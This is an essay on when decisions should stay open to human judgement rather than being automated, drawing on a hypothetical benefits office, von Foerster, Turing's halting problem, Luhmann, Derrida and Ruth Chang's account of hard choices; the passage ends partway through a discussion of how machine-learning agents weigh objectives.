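# Keeping Decisions Open to Human Judgement When Systems Can Automate Them

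## Which decisions are at issue, and what it means to leave one open

An automated decision is one that a system makes and that takes effect without a person deciding the case. Legal definitions differ on how much human involvement stops a decision from counting as automated. Governments automate decisions about taxes and benefits, and companies automate decisions about loans and job applications. Often the system only applies a rule that somebody has already set. Other decisions require somebody to make a choice and answer for it, and people disagree about whether a system should ever take these over. They disagree partly because "leaving a decision open" can mean at least three things.

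### One benefits office, three questions

Take a benefits office. A woman who works irregular shifts draws a benefit that the office pays only while her income stays below a limit. The office goes back over her file, concludes that it paid her too much, and asks for the money back. Three questions come up:

- Was her income in the weeks concerned below the limit? (the income question)
- Should the office waive repayment because of the hardship it would cause her? (the waiver question)
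- Should the hardship rule, which lets officials waive a debt when recovery would be too harsh, exist in its present form? (the rule question)

The office is invented, but Australian law has a close counterpart to each question.

The income question is mostly the easy one, because the limit and her income are both numbers and anyone who follows the rules correctly gets the same answer. Heinz von Foerster's *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991) calls such questions decidable, because the framework in which they are asked already fixes the answer. That framework has to include a rule about which income belongs to which fortnight, and the choice of rule can change the answer. The Parliament of Australia's (2025) digest of a 2025 bill gives the example of a hypothetical jobseeker whose pay periods do not line up with the benefit fortnights. If officials count earnings in the fortnight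 they were earned, the benefit comes to $526.50 over two fortnights. If they spread each pay evenly over the days it covers, the benefit comes to $463.80, and the person owes $62.70.

Both sums are arithmetically correct. For earnings before December 2020, the law did not allow officials to spread pay across benefit fortnights, but the agency did so for decades. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) now sets the order of methods for any new calculation about those years. If officials' information identifies the fortnight in which the money was earned, they count it in that fortnight. If they know only the pay period, they divide the pay by the days in that period and multiply by the days that fall in the benefit fortnight. If they know neither, they count the money in the fortnight in which it arrived. A program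 could apply these rules. Under the Act, the income question has one answer because Parliament chose a method.

Nobody has written a list like that for the waiver question. The nearest Australian provision, quoted in a Federal Court of Australia judgment, begins "The Secretary may waive" (the Secretary is the head of the department) and requires special circumstances, beyond financial hardship alone, that make a waiver desirable. The invented office is more generous, because in Australia a debtor whose only ground is lack of money can at most get a write-off, which pauses recovery. *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances*, in the Guides to Social Policy Law, the manual for Australian officials, cites a tribunal's view from 1984 that the expression "special circumstances" is by its nature "incapable of precise or exhaustive definition". In one of the manual's examples, the Secretary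 waived the debt of someone who could have repaid it when it arose but had become homeless by the time of the review. Officials can also waive part of a debt, say 20% or 50%. Two careful officials could read the same file and lawfully reach different results, one waiving half the debt and the other all of it.

The rule question is for the legislature, and Australia's Parliament reopened it in 2025. Until that December, officials could not grant a special-circumstances waiver if the debt came from a false statement that the debtor or anyone else had knowingly made. This shut out people whose abusive partners had lied to the agency or forced them to lie. Officials can now waive such a debt if the debtor did not know of another person's lie, or if the debtor's own conduct was "justified in the circumstances". According to the Parliament of Australia's digest, Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy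 group, worried that this phrase would become another hurdle for victims of violence and wanted Parliament to remove all the conditions. Better information about debtors would help with that dispute, but it would not settle how much the state should ask of people before it forgives their debts.

### Three meanings of "open"

The question of what the hardship rule should be is open because no other rule settles it. Constitutions and human-rights law limit what a legislature may enact, but many versions of the rule would fall within those limits, and whoever chooses one is accountable for the choice. This is roughly what von Foerster meant by an undecidable question.

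Lawmakers could have settled the waiver question with a rule, but they gave a person the power to decide instead. They could have enacted a table that waived, for example, half the debt of anyone who is homeless at the time of review and a quarter for anyone with a serious illness. But if the tribunal was right that nobody can define special circumstances exhaustively, any table would leave out some deserving cases. On that view, the waiver question is also open partly because no rule could decide it adequately. Disagreements over automating waivers are often about whether such a rule is possible.

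The income question is open only in the sense that someone can reopen it. The answer stands for now, but the claimant can ask for a review, a court can find the method unlawful, and Parliament can change the method. Sweeting's *Undeciding the Decidable* argues for taking this sense seriously, because frameworks contain existing injustices and so the questions they have already decided need attention too.

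A decision can be open in one of the three senses and closed in another. A waiver takes judgement to grant, but once an official has granted it, the office can never recover the money, whereas officials can reverse a write-off when the debtor's circumstances change. The chance to reopen a decision can also lapse. The Parliament of Australia set a new method for old earnings and declared that past decisions had never been invalid merely because officials spread income across fortnights. The minister argued that the alternative was to recalculate potentially millions of debts by hand. Reopening the question after the first hundred cases would have taken far less work.

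### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers have older terms for some of these differences. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an official or a judge gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. "Waive any debt under $250" is a rule, and "waive where there are special circumstances" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for the official and for the person trying to predict how the standard will apply to her. So a rule tends to be worth the extra work of writing it when similar cases come up by the thousand, as they do in a benefits office.

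A rule can be complicated. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, and the procedure for old earnings is detailed but still a rule. A provision can also move across the line between a standard and a rule. Under most of the Australian benefit statutes, officials used to waive a debt if it was below $200 and not cost-effective to recover, with an exception for some debts that they could deduct from later payments. The 2025 Act removed the cost-effectiveness test and the exception, raised the threshold to $250 and tied it to inflation, so the decision is now almost entirely a comparison of the debt with the threshold.

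A rule covers some cases it should not and misses some that it should cover. With the $250 threshold, a debtor who owes $249 pays nothing even if they have ample savings, while a destitute debtor who owes $251 gets no help from the small-debt rule and has to ask for a special-circumstances waiver.

A discretionary power lets an authority choose among "several legally admissible decisions" the one it finds most appropriate. This definition, which is still useful, comes from *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. Officials must pursue the purpose for which the law gave them the power, weigh only the factors relevant to the case, and avoid unfair discrimination, so a hardship official who waives debts for her friends is acting outside her discretion. Officials should apply general guidelines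 consistently while taking account of each case's particular circumstances, and a court or another independent body can check that they stayed within the law.

The Australian waiver contains both a standard ("special circumstances") and a discretion (conferred by "may"), so the two are easy to confuse, but a law can contain one without the other. If the law read "the office must waive a debt if recovery would be unfair", the official would need judgement to decide what is unfair, but she would have to waive the debt once she found that recovery would be unfair. If it read "the office may waive any debt under $250", anybody could tell which debts qualify, and the official would still be free to refuse.

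The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar distinction using the example of a sergeant, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare retell. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced men has to use judgement, but his orders contain the standard. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has discretion in the strong sense, although others may still criticise his choice. Dworkin separated both cases from that of an umpire whose call nobody can overturn. The umpire has the last word on whether the runner reached the base before the ball, but that doesn't make him free to decide it either way. The distinction also applies to software, because an office can make a program's output final without giving anyone or anything a choice.

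### Degrees of automation

An office can use a system for the waiver question in several ways, which differ in what the official still does.

- Advice: the system summarises the woman's file and perhaps suggests waiving half. An official decides.
- Approval of each output: the system drafts the decision, and nothing takes effect until an official signs it.
- Power to stop: the system issues decisions by itself while an official watches and can halt it.
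- No person: the decision takes effect and nobody in the office looks at it, unless perhaps the woman complains.

In the last two arrangements the decisions are automated, because no person decides the woman's case before the outcome reaches her. Advice and approval are formally not automated decisions, but whether that holds in practice depends largely on what the official does before signing.

This scale covers only deciding, which is one part of the work. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) divides the work into three roles. A "moderator" notices a problem and turns it into a definite question, a "generator" produces and evaluates possible solutions, and a "decider" selects one. A person, a machine or some mixture of the two can fill each role. Suppose the office has 10,000 debtors and a program picks out 400 who may be in hardship.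 Officials then carefully decide all 400 cases themselves. No official considers whether the other 9,600 should go on repaying, yet someone who looked only at the last step would report that people make all the waiver decisions.

Lawmakers can also make a person responsible for a decision that no person made. Australia's student-assistance law now lets the Secretary use computer programs, under the Secretary's control, to waive small debts and to apply a related provision on amounts that the state does not recover. The law treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own. The new power does not cover waivers for special circumstances.

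### The opposing positions

Some people would automate any decision that a machine can make better or faster. Keir Starmer, as UK prime minister, adopted a version of this view for the civil service. TechRadar's *UK PM says AI should soon replace civil servants* reports his principle that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better and quicker to the same standard. On this view, an office should leave a decision to a human only as long as that gives better results.

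A second camp would reserve some kinds of decisions for people, however well a machine performs. Bellenguez and her co-authors give two reasons. They argue that an algorithm cannot bear responsibility because it is not autonomous or conscious and does not act voluntarily. They also argue that the people who handle cases have a practical wisdom about exceptions and conflicts that they cannot fully hand over to designers in advance.

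Others accept automation, even of hard cases, so long as the people affected can contest every decision. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on administrative law, offers some support for this view, arguing that machines cannot be held accountable, so authorities should treat an algorithmic decision as if an official had made it. The principles that then apply include internal review and a right to appeal.

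The camps would hardly disagree about the income question, provided the claimant can get a mistake corrected. They disagree about the waiver question. The first camp would let a program decide if it granted better waivers, but would need a way to measure how good a waiver is. The second would keep an official in charge of the decision even if the program did better, and the third would let the program decide if the woman could then have someone review her case. The rule question is harder for the first camp, because the dispute is about what makes one hardship rule better than another.

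## Von Foerster's argument that only undecidable questions can be decided

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, set out his argument about decidable and undecidable questions in a talk to family therapists in Paris. Sweeting's *Undeciding the Decidable* dates the talk to 1990 and its first printing to 1992, although one circulating copy is headed 1991. The central sentence, which von Foerster calls his metaphysical postulate, only seems contradictory: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide."

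### The argument step by step

Von Foerster starts by asking whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. Anyone can answer in under two seconds by looking at the last digit, and a number with seven million digits would take no longer. Checking whether it is divisible by 3 takes slightly longer (the digits add up to 33, so it is). The person answering only does the calculation, because whoever chose the framework, here whole numbers and a meaning for "divisible", had already fixed the answer.

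With other questions, no chain of logical steps leads to a yes or a no. Nothing forces a person to answer them one way, so she is free to choose and therefore responsible for her choice. Von Foerster contrasts necessity with choice, not chance, so tossing a coin would not be the kind of choice he means.

The apparent contradiction in von Foerster's postulate comes from two meanings of "decide". It can mean finding out, as when a mathematician decides whether a number is prime, or choosing, as when a parliament decides who gets hardship relief. Read this way, the postulate is that people choose an answer only where no rule has fixed one, which is close to true by definition. The more substantial claims are that somebody chose every framework, and that whoever answers an open question cannot pass the responsibility to someone else.

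People still try to pass on responsibility for these decisions, and von Foerster lists some of their methods. In a hierarchy, everyone can say "I was told to". Politicians say they have no choice, and he compares them to Pontius Pilate. Others appeal to objectivity and present their findings as if no one had made them. He gives the example of a murderer whose sanity is in question. He thinks nobody can know whether the man was insane, so an expert who says he was is responsible for saying so.

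His suspicion of objectivity comes from his own field. Cybernetics studies systems that act, sense the result and adjust, as a thermostat does. Second-order cybernetics includes the observer in the system she observes. For example, a therapist who watches a family quarrel changes the quarrel by being there. Von Foerster thinks people who see themselves as outside observers end up telling others "thou shalt", while people who see themselves as participants can only tell themselves "I shall".

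That is an ethics for one person at a time, and it doesn't suit a public office very well. An official deciding on a waiver exercises the state's power over somebody else, and the law limits which reasons she may use. Sweeting similarly complains that the approach is a good antidote to moralising but gives limited help where there is conflict, inequality or a need to act collectively.

### Trivial machines and the number of choices

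In *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his papers, Von Foerster (2003) describes a "trivial machine", which leaves nothing open because it always gives the same output for the same input. If it adds 2, then 5 gives 7 today and will still give 7 in a million years. Another example turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. There are 24 ways to scramble four letters, and an experimenter can identify this one in four trials.

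A non-trivial machine has an inner state that changes as it runs, so the same input can give a different output next time. Von Foerster tells how his colleague W. Ross Ashby built a small one with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, and asked graduate students to work out its rule. They were still working at six the next morning, and Ashby then told them there were 10<sup>126</sup> possibilities.

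The story shows less than von Foerster wants. A full description of such a machine is a table with 16 entries (four inputs times four states), and each entry can take 16 values (four outputs times four next states). That makes 16<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, possible tables, far fewer than 10<sup>126</sup>. A large count doesn't make a machine unknowable, because each trial can rule out many candidates at once, as with the letter machine, which had 24 candidates and took only four trials.

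Being unpredictable doesn't make a machine free, because its builder fixed every step. Von Foerster describes non-trivial machines as "synthetically determined". If the benefits office ran a program that granted a debtor a waiver on Monday but would have refused the same request on Tuesday because a hidden counter had moved on, we wouldn't call that discretion.

Von Foerster disliked turning people into trivial machines, and he joked that schools were "trivialization institutes" that teach a child who gives surprising answers to say "six" when asked for two times three. Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, extends the worry to people who live among algorithms, but defines a trivial machine differently, as one that cannot reflect on itself. In von Foerster's sense, triviality is sometimes what a claimant should want. If two women earned the same amounts in the same fortnights,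 the office should give both the same answer to the income question.

His advice for everything else is to "act always so as to increase the number of choices". This has the "thou shalt" form that he had just rejected, and it doesn't specify whose choices or which ones. An office could increase a debtor's choices by offering her forty repayment plans and no waiver, without helping her much. Some researchers have tried to turn the imperative into a number that a program can maximise. Nadin (2021) rejects this reading in *Foresight AND Hindsight*.

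### Different things under one word

Von Foerster applies "undecidable" to unprovable mathematical statements, events nobody saw, and choices about values. The freedom he describes follows clearly only for choices about values.

One of his mathematical examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (12 is 5 + 7, and 20 is 17 + 3). Nobody had proved it when he spoke. He argues that the search is still worthwhile because the framework of mathematics "guarantees" a path from any point in it to any other. He soon brings up Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorem shows that there is no such guarantee. In its modern form, the theorem is that any consistent system of axioms that contains enough arithmetic, and has rules a machine could check, leaves some arithmetical statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. Goldbach's conjecture might be one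 of them. Andrew Wiles proved von Foerster's other example, Fermat's Last Theorem, a few years after the talk, though nothing had guaranteed that a proof existed.

Even if Goldbach's conjecture turned out to be unprovable from the usual axioms, nobody would be free to choose the answer. If the conjecture is false, a computer checking the even numbers one by one will eventually find one that breaks it, which settles the question. So the question could stay unsettled only if the conjecture were true. A mathematician could declare it false and build a consistent theory on that, but she would be wrong about ordinary numbers.

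Von Foerster's example of an unobserved event is the origin of the universe, which he calls undecidable because "Nobody was there to watch it" and people give many different accounts of it. This argument is weak, because the benefits office can usually establish what the woman earned from her payslips even though nobody there watched her work her shifts.

*Undeciding the Decidable* quotes a better answer that von Foerster gave later, when interviewers suggested that astrophysicists might make the Big Bang a decidable question. He replied that astrophysics, like chess, has rules, and that anyone who agrees to play by them can reach conclusions, but the choice of game remains undecidable. This reply saves his position but also changes it, because arithmetic is a game in the same sense. "Decidable" and "undecidable" then no longer divide questions into two groups, since the same question can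 be decidable for an official who works within a framework and open for someone who asks whether to use that framework. The Australian rules on old earnings fit this description well.

The hardship rule is the kind of case that best suits the postulate, because nothing forces a parliament to adopt one version. But some versions are still better than others. A rule that forgives the debts of people whose surnames begin with A is logically possible, but it would be a terrible rule. Von Foerster says very little about choices where reasons count but don't settle the matter. These include the cases that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity, in which neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good.

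### The halting problem

Computer science uses "undecidable" in its own sense, which people often bring into arguments about what machines can and can't decide. *Equivalence of Halting Problem to Convergence of Power Series* (2025) defines a problem as decidable if some method correctly answers every instance of it in a finite number of steps. The word therefore applies to a whole class of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which.

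The best-known undecidable problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, give a short version of the proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Checker, that takes any program and any input and always correctly outputs whether the program would stop.
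2. Use Checker to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Contrary stops, then Checker must have output "runs forever", which was wrong. If Contrary runs forever, then Checker must have output "stops", which was also wrong.
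4. Checker was supposed never to be wrong, so nobody can write it.

The result doesn't depend on feeding a program to itself, which can look like a trick. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives it from another known result, that no method can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) puts it, "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting". Programmers can write checkers that recognise many kinds of endless loop, but every checker will give a wrong answer or no answer for infinitely many programs. Rice's theorem extends the limit from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies it to automated content moderation,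 code review and checks on whether AI systems are "aligned", and concludes that their guarantees can never be total. That is right if "total" means that one method works on all programs, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program does what she wants.

An office can still compute the answer to the income question. The program goes through a finite list of pay periods, does a few sums for each and stops, and a programmer can confirm that it finishes by reading the code. The same is true of a program that scores hardship and grants a waiver above some threshold. The halting problem is therefore not a reason to keep that program from deciding waivers, though there may be other good reasons.

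The proof also doesn't show that people can do what programs can't. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about humans. People are under the same limit if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, and nobody has shown that it couldn't. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies a related argument to anything that makes decisions by computing and can simulate both itself and other deciders. Such a decider can't always answer questions about its own future decisions. Under a time limit, working out in advance what it will decide takes longer than deciding.

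*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that, for any AI system meeting certain conditions, there are planning tasks that humans can provably solve and the system can't. The main conditions are that the system is accurate and that people trust it to be. The tasks come from a halting question of the kind that defeats Checker, built around the particular system. People can answer it because they reason about the system from outside and assume it is accurate. A second program that started from the same assumption could presumably answer it too, in which case the advantage comes from being outside the system, not from being human.

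### Do these theorems limit moral machines?

Englert and colleagues make the most careful attempt to draw a moral conclusion from the halting problem. They imagine a railway engineer with a criminal past who delivers new software for controlling the switches. She may have reformed, or she may have hidden an instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. A robot with the full source code must decide whether to detain her. It must eventually let her go if the code is safe and keep her if the code is malicious. The code determines the one right choice, but no algorithm can make that choice correctly for every program she might deliver. This holds even if she truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly, because the robot would still have to rule out a hidden instruction for every possible input.

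The proof works, although the paper acknowledges that the situation is artificial. It is most useful here as a contrast with von Foerster's argument. He holds that people are free in answering undecidable questions because those questions have no fixed answer. The robot's question does have a fixed answer, which the robot may be unable to find, so it would be absurd to tell the robot that it may choose whichever answer it likes. In von Foerster's terms the question is decidable, even though the problem it belongs to is undecidable in Turing's sense.

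There is also a practical way around the problem, and the authors recommend a version of it. The buyer can require the supplier to deliver each program with a proof that a computer can check, and reject any program that comes without one. The buyer then doesn't have to judge every program that anyone might write. Some safe programs will be rejected too, but nobody will be held in a cell while the robot computes its decision.

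The paper describes how its theorem could be misused. A government whose autonomous weapon had killed the wrong people could call the failure "provably" unavoidable and refuse to answer for it. Von Foerster would have recognised this as the excuse "I have no choice", with a mathematical proof offered in support. The theorem shows that no algorithm gets every case right, but somebody still chose to deploy the weapon knowing that.

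Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes the stronger claim that machines which learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents. In his example, a military drone has locked on to an airbase when civilians gather beside the target. The drone has to reconsider, and if its calculation never finishes, it will carry on and strike without having decided to. He argues that, because of the halting problem, no separate machine could verify with certainty that the drone will always reach a decision. Since a moral agent must always reach one, he concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent.

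This doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible machine, but the military only needs one that works for this drone. A machine may also reach a decision even if nobody can prove in advance that it will. The designers could guarantee an outcome by adding a timer that aborts the strike if the calculation hasn't finished after two seconds. The example also depends on a human operator who would "always decide on a new action". Passamonti gives no argument for this, and people can freeze or fall asleep on duty without ceasing to be moral agents.

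The important detail in the drone example is that the drone strikes when its calculation fails. Somebody had to choose that default and could have chosen the opposite. This is the kind of choice von Foerster had in mind, and it has nothing to do with Turing.

Other papers make cruder mistakes. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) describes an AI agent whose behaviour depends on whether some other program halts. No general method can tell whether agents of this kind will settle into stable behaviour. The paper then extends this conclusion to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model. This doesn't follow, because a class of cases can defeat every general method even when most of the cases are easy to decide. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) contains a "proof" that nobody can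 decide whether a good action is good. The proof works because the paper defines a good action as an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, and so builds the conclusion into the definition.

A writer can mention Gödel's theorems without overreaching. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compares its results with Gödel's, but explicitly presents the comparison as a historical analogy and derives nothing from his work. Von Foerster's use of Gödel is best read the same way. His argument about freedom and responsibility doesn't need the theorem and is clearer without it.

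### Reopening the question or leaving it open

Von Foerster's argument leaves unclear who is responsible for a framework. If a framework has already decided a question, the official who applies it seems not to be responsible for the answer, yet von Foerster doesn't accept "I was told to" as an excuse. *Undeciding the Decidable* tries to resolve this by dividing the responsibility. Someone who answers a decidable question is responsible for getting it right but not for what the right answer is, while someone who answers an undecidable question is responsible for the answer itself and its consequences. Professionals who work under a code of practice are responsible for complying with it, and the team that drafts the code is responsible for its contents. Either can also refuse to take part, and they are responsible for that choice too.

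Sweeting uses "undeciding" to mean going back to the framework and treating it as something people could have chosen differently. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees only in Euclid's geometry, which is one of several. Someone who learns this and goes back to Euclid will give the same answer as before, but has now chosen the framework that produces it. Sweeting also gives the example of the Montreal police, who had no right to strike and protested about their pensions by wearing brightly coloured trousers with their uniforms. The uniform rule still existed, but they had stopped treating it as beyond question.

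For example, when the Australian agency unlawfully spread income across fortnights, checking the sums again would have found nothing wrong, so somebody had to question the method.

Sweeting accordingly rereads von Foerster's imperative. "Choices" can mean the things people choose between or the acts of choosing, and Sweeting takes it in the second sense, as advice to act so that there are more decisions to make. A benefits office could follow this advice by having someone decide, every few years, whether to keep its method of counting income. Sweeting concedes that the advice conflicts with the need to act, because nobody can question frameworks forever. Sweeting says less about who should reopen decisions. If each caseworker reconsidered the method for each claimant, people with identical earnings would get different benefits, so a court or a parliament should be the one to reconsider a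 rule like this.

Sometimes it may be better not to answer an undecidable question at all. Ranulph Glanville, another cybernetician, proposed this for von Foerster's deepest question, whether people are part of the universe or stand apart from it. In a passage that Sweeting quotes, Glanville calls himself "a guardian of the undecidable question" and wants to stop anyone from forcing one answer on others as the truth. He is happy not to choose an answer himself. That is reasonable for a question of metaphysics, but a benefits office can't do the same, because the woman still owes the money if nobody decides on her waiver. The closest an office can come to Glanville's position is to decide her case and keep anyone from treating the decision as the final answer on what counts as hardship.

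The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann took up von Foerster's postulate in his theory of organisations, which he saw as made up of decisions that people communicate to each other. When an office announces a decision, it also reveals that there was an alternative. If the reasons for the decision were conclusive, there was nothing to decide, and if they weren't, people can ask why the office didn't choose differently. Luhmann called this the paradox of decision-making. Organisations cope by hiding the paradox. *The Generative Potential of Luhmann's Theorizing for Paradox Research* (2021) discusses this as "deparadoxization". Managers point to a rule, a superior, an expert or last year's decision, which lets people get on with their work.

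These are much the same devices that von Foerster condemned as ways of escaping responsibility. Luhmann sees them as how organisations manage to function, and he has a point, since an office that had to defend every decision from first principles could not do its work. But these devices can also hide choices that somebody ought to defend. A program's output could serve as another such device, alongside the rule and the superior.

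The French philosopher Jacques Derrida argued in "Force of Law", which began as a lecture at a New York law school in 1989, that a decision must pass through the undecidable to be free, because otherwise it only carries out a programme. He compares a judge who merely applies a rule to a calculating machine, and he considers her no more just than one who ignores the rules and improvises, even though she may act lawfully. To be just, a judge must follow the law and also judge afresh that it deserves to be followed in this case, before she knows everything she would like to know. Even afterwards she can't be certain that she decided justly.

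In easy cases like the income question, von Foerster's argument gives no reason to keep a person involved, because the framework has fixed the answer. On Derrida's view, a program could get the amount right and the result would be lawful, but nobody would have done the woman justice, since nobody would have considered whether the rule should apply to her. He still thought that justice requires people to calculate as well as they can. But nobody can observe whether a judge has passed through the undecidable. The woman gets the same letter whether an official agonises over her file or signs it out of habit. She would probably care more about whether the amount was right, and whether anyone would listen if it wasn't.

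## Choices in which no option is better and the options are not equal

Suppose an official has narrowed the waiver decision to waiving all of the woman's debt or half of it. A full waiver would do more for the woman, but a half waiver would be fairer to people in similar trouble who have repaid what they owed. After careful thought, the official finds that neither option is better overall. She wouldn't call them equally good either, because they are good in such different ways.

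When no option is better and the options are not equal, Ruth Chang says they are "on a par". She calls this relation parity and the choice between such options a hard choice. As Chang (2017) uses the term in *Hard Choices*, a hard choice need not be painful or important, so even choosing a dessert can be one. Cutting off your arm to save your life is painful, but it isn't a hard choice in her sense because you know which option is better.

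### The small-improvement test

Economists usually assume that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also assume her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. With a few technical conditions added, such a person behaves as if she had given every option a number and chosen the one with the highest number.

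Chang argues that rational people can break the completeness assumption. Her argument, with desserts, goes like this:

1. Someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and judges that neither tastes better to her.
2. She adds whipped cream to the pie and judges that it now tastes better than it did.
3. She compares the improved pie with the sorbet and still judges that neither tastes better.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, anything better than the pie would have been better than the sorbet too. The pie with cream isn't, so the two were never equal.

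The official can run the same test. Suppose she could improve the full waiver slightly by publishing her reasons, so that other debtors could see why she granted it. She would prefer this to a full waiver without published reasons, but she may still find it no better than the half waiver.

Other philosophers had used versions of this argument to show that some options can't be compared at all. Chang thinks they can be compared, and that parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. In her account, the difference between two options favours the better one if there is one, is zero if they are equal, and is more than zero but favours neither if they are on a par. Her example is two student essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. They are in the same "neighbourhood" of quality but very unlike each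 other.

Two options that are each on a par with a third may not be on a par with each other. The pie with cream and the plain pie are each on a par with the sorbet, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. To use the idea, a programmer would also need to know how large a neighbourhood is, and Chang concedes that it needs more detail before anyone can apply it to every case.

### Ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

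One objection is that the person just doesn't know which option is better. Someone holding two jars of coins may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a coin to one of them. Her answers follow the same pattern as in the dessert test, although one jar must be heavier or the two must weigh the same. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to distinguish parity from ignorance.

Chang replies that people have authority over some questions, such as what tastes better to them right now. The taster isn't missing a hidden fact, and if the dollop of cream was too small to notice, she can add another. Chang argues that if such choices can be hard even when the chooser knows everything relevant, we should expect the same of bigger ones.

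This works well for desserts, but the official doesn't have the authority over what is fair to other debtors that a person has over her own tastes, so she could be wrong about it. Chang answers that the official doesn't need knowledge, only "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence to act given what is at stake. But Chang also says that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, so ignorance will be hardest to rule out in the decisions that public offices most need to get right.

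In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) suggests asking whether the choice would still be hard if the person knew everything relevant, including what matters and how much. Nobody can fully run this test, but it is still useful. If a doctor's report on the woman's health might settle the question, the official should get the report before concluding that her options are on a par.

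Chang also rejects the idea that choices are hard because the options are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. A slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement share no such unit, yet the achievement is plainly worth more.

Incomparability is the stronger claim that no comparison holds between the options at all. Chang argues that if this were true of hard choices, people could only "plump" for an option, without guidance from reasons. She points out that people do deliberate about careers and sometimes conclude rationally that they have most reason to choose one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz disagreed. He thought that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose it over a banana even if the two are incomparable. Chang replies that if the want already counted when the person compared the fruits, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, he has changed the question. Chang's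 own account of how people resolve hard choices also brings in a new reason after the comparison, so Raz could object to it in a similar way.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that hard choices come from vagueness. For example, there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and anyone who needs a definition can draw the line where they like. Chang says little about this view in *Hard Choices*. She rejects it mainly because it implies that an arbitrary ruling is always a rational way to settle a hard choice, which she denies.

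### Coin flips and commitment

Chang claims in *Human in the Loop!* that choosing at random is always "intrinsically permissible" under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never in a hard choice. "Intrinsically" means judged only by how the options relate to each other, so someone who faces a hard choice in a hurry might still have a good reason to flip a coin.

Chang uses this claim to argue that existing ways of handling uncertainty in machines won't work for hard choices, but both halves of it are open to doubt. A doctor who is unsure which of two drugs is safer should look it up rather than toss a coin, and if she can't, she should go by the odds. Chang compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, but people usually know something about what is in the boxes.

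Chang's other writing also makes it hard to see why tossing a coin is wrong. *Hard Choices* allows two rational responses when options are on a par. A person can commit, which means putting her will behind some feature of an option. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gives herself a new reason to be a philosopher, and this can make philosophy the better choice for her. Or she can drift, taking the safest path or the one that pleases her parents without standing behind it. Chang considers drifting rational because it doesn't go against the balance of reasons, but neither does tossing a coin between the same two options.

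Perhaps the difference is that the drifter still chooses intentionally. The woman with the debt would certainly object if the office tossed a coin over her waiver, but she would probably object just as strongly if the options were exactly equal, and in that case Chang thinks picking arbitrarily is fine. Her complaint seems to be that nobody took her case seriously, and it doesn't depend on parity.

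Commitment also suits personal choices better than official ones. If two people with the same talents commit to different careers, nothing has gone wrong, and Chang thinks people make themselves who they are through such commitments. But if two officials with identical cases commit to different values, one debtor has to pay and another doesn't. An office could avoid this by committing as a body and applying that commitment to all later cases, but it would then be partway to writing a rule.

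### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Whether a machine could deal with such choices is the subject of a paper by the philosopher Kangyu Wang, presented in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, separates two problems. To identify a hard choice is to notice that neither option is preferred and that the chooser isn't indifferent. To resolve it is to settle it by deliberating. He argues that current machine-learning agents can't do either, because of the methods they use to balance several objectives. (He calls the options in a hard choice "incommensurable", which is a different use of the word from Chang's.)

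One of these methods is the weighted sum, in which the designer scores each option on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. According to Chang, engineers often choose the weights by trying some, looking at the outputs and adjusting until the results seem acceptable (*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford).

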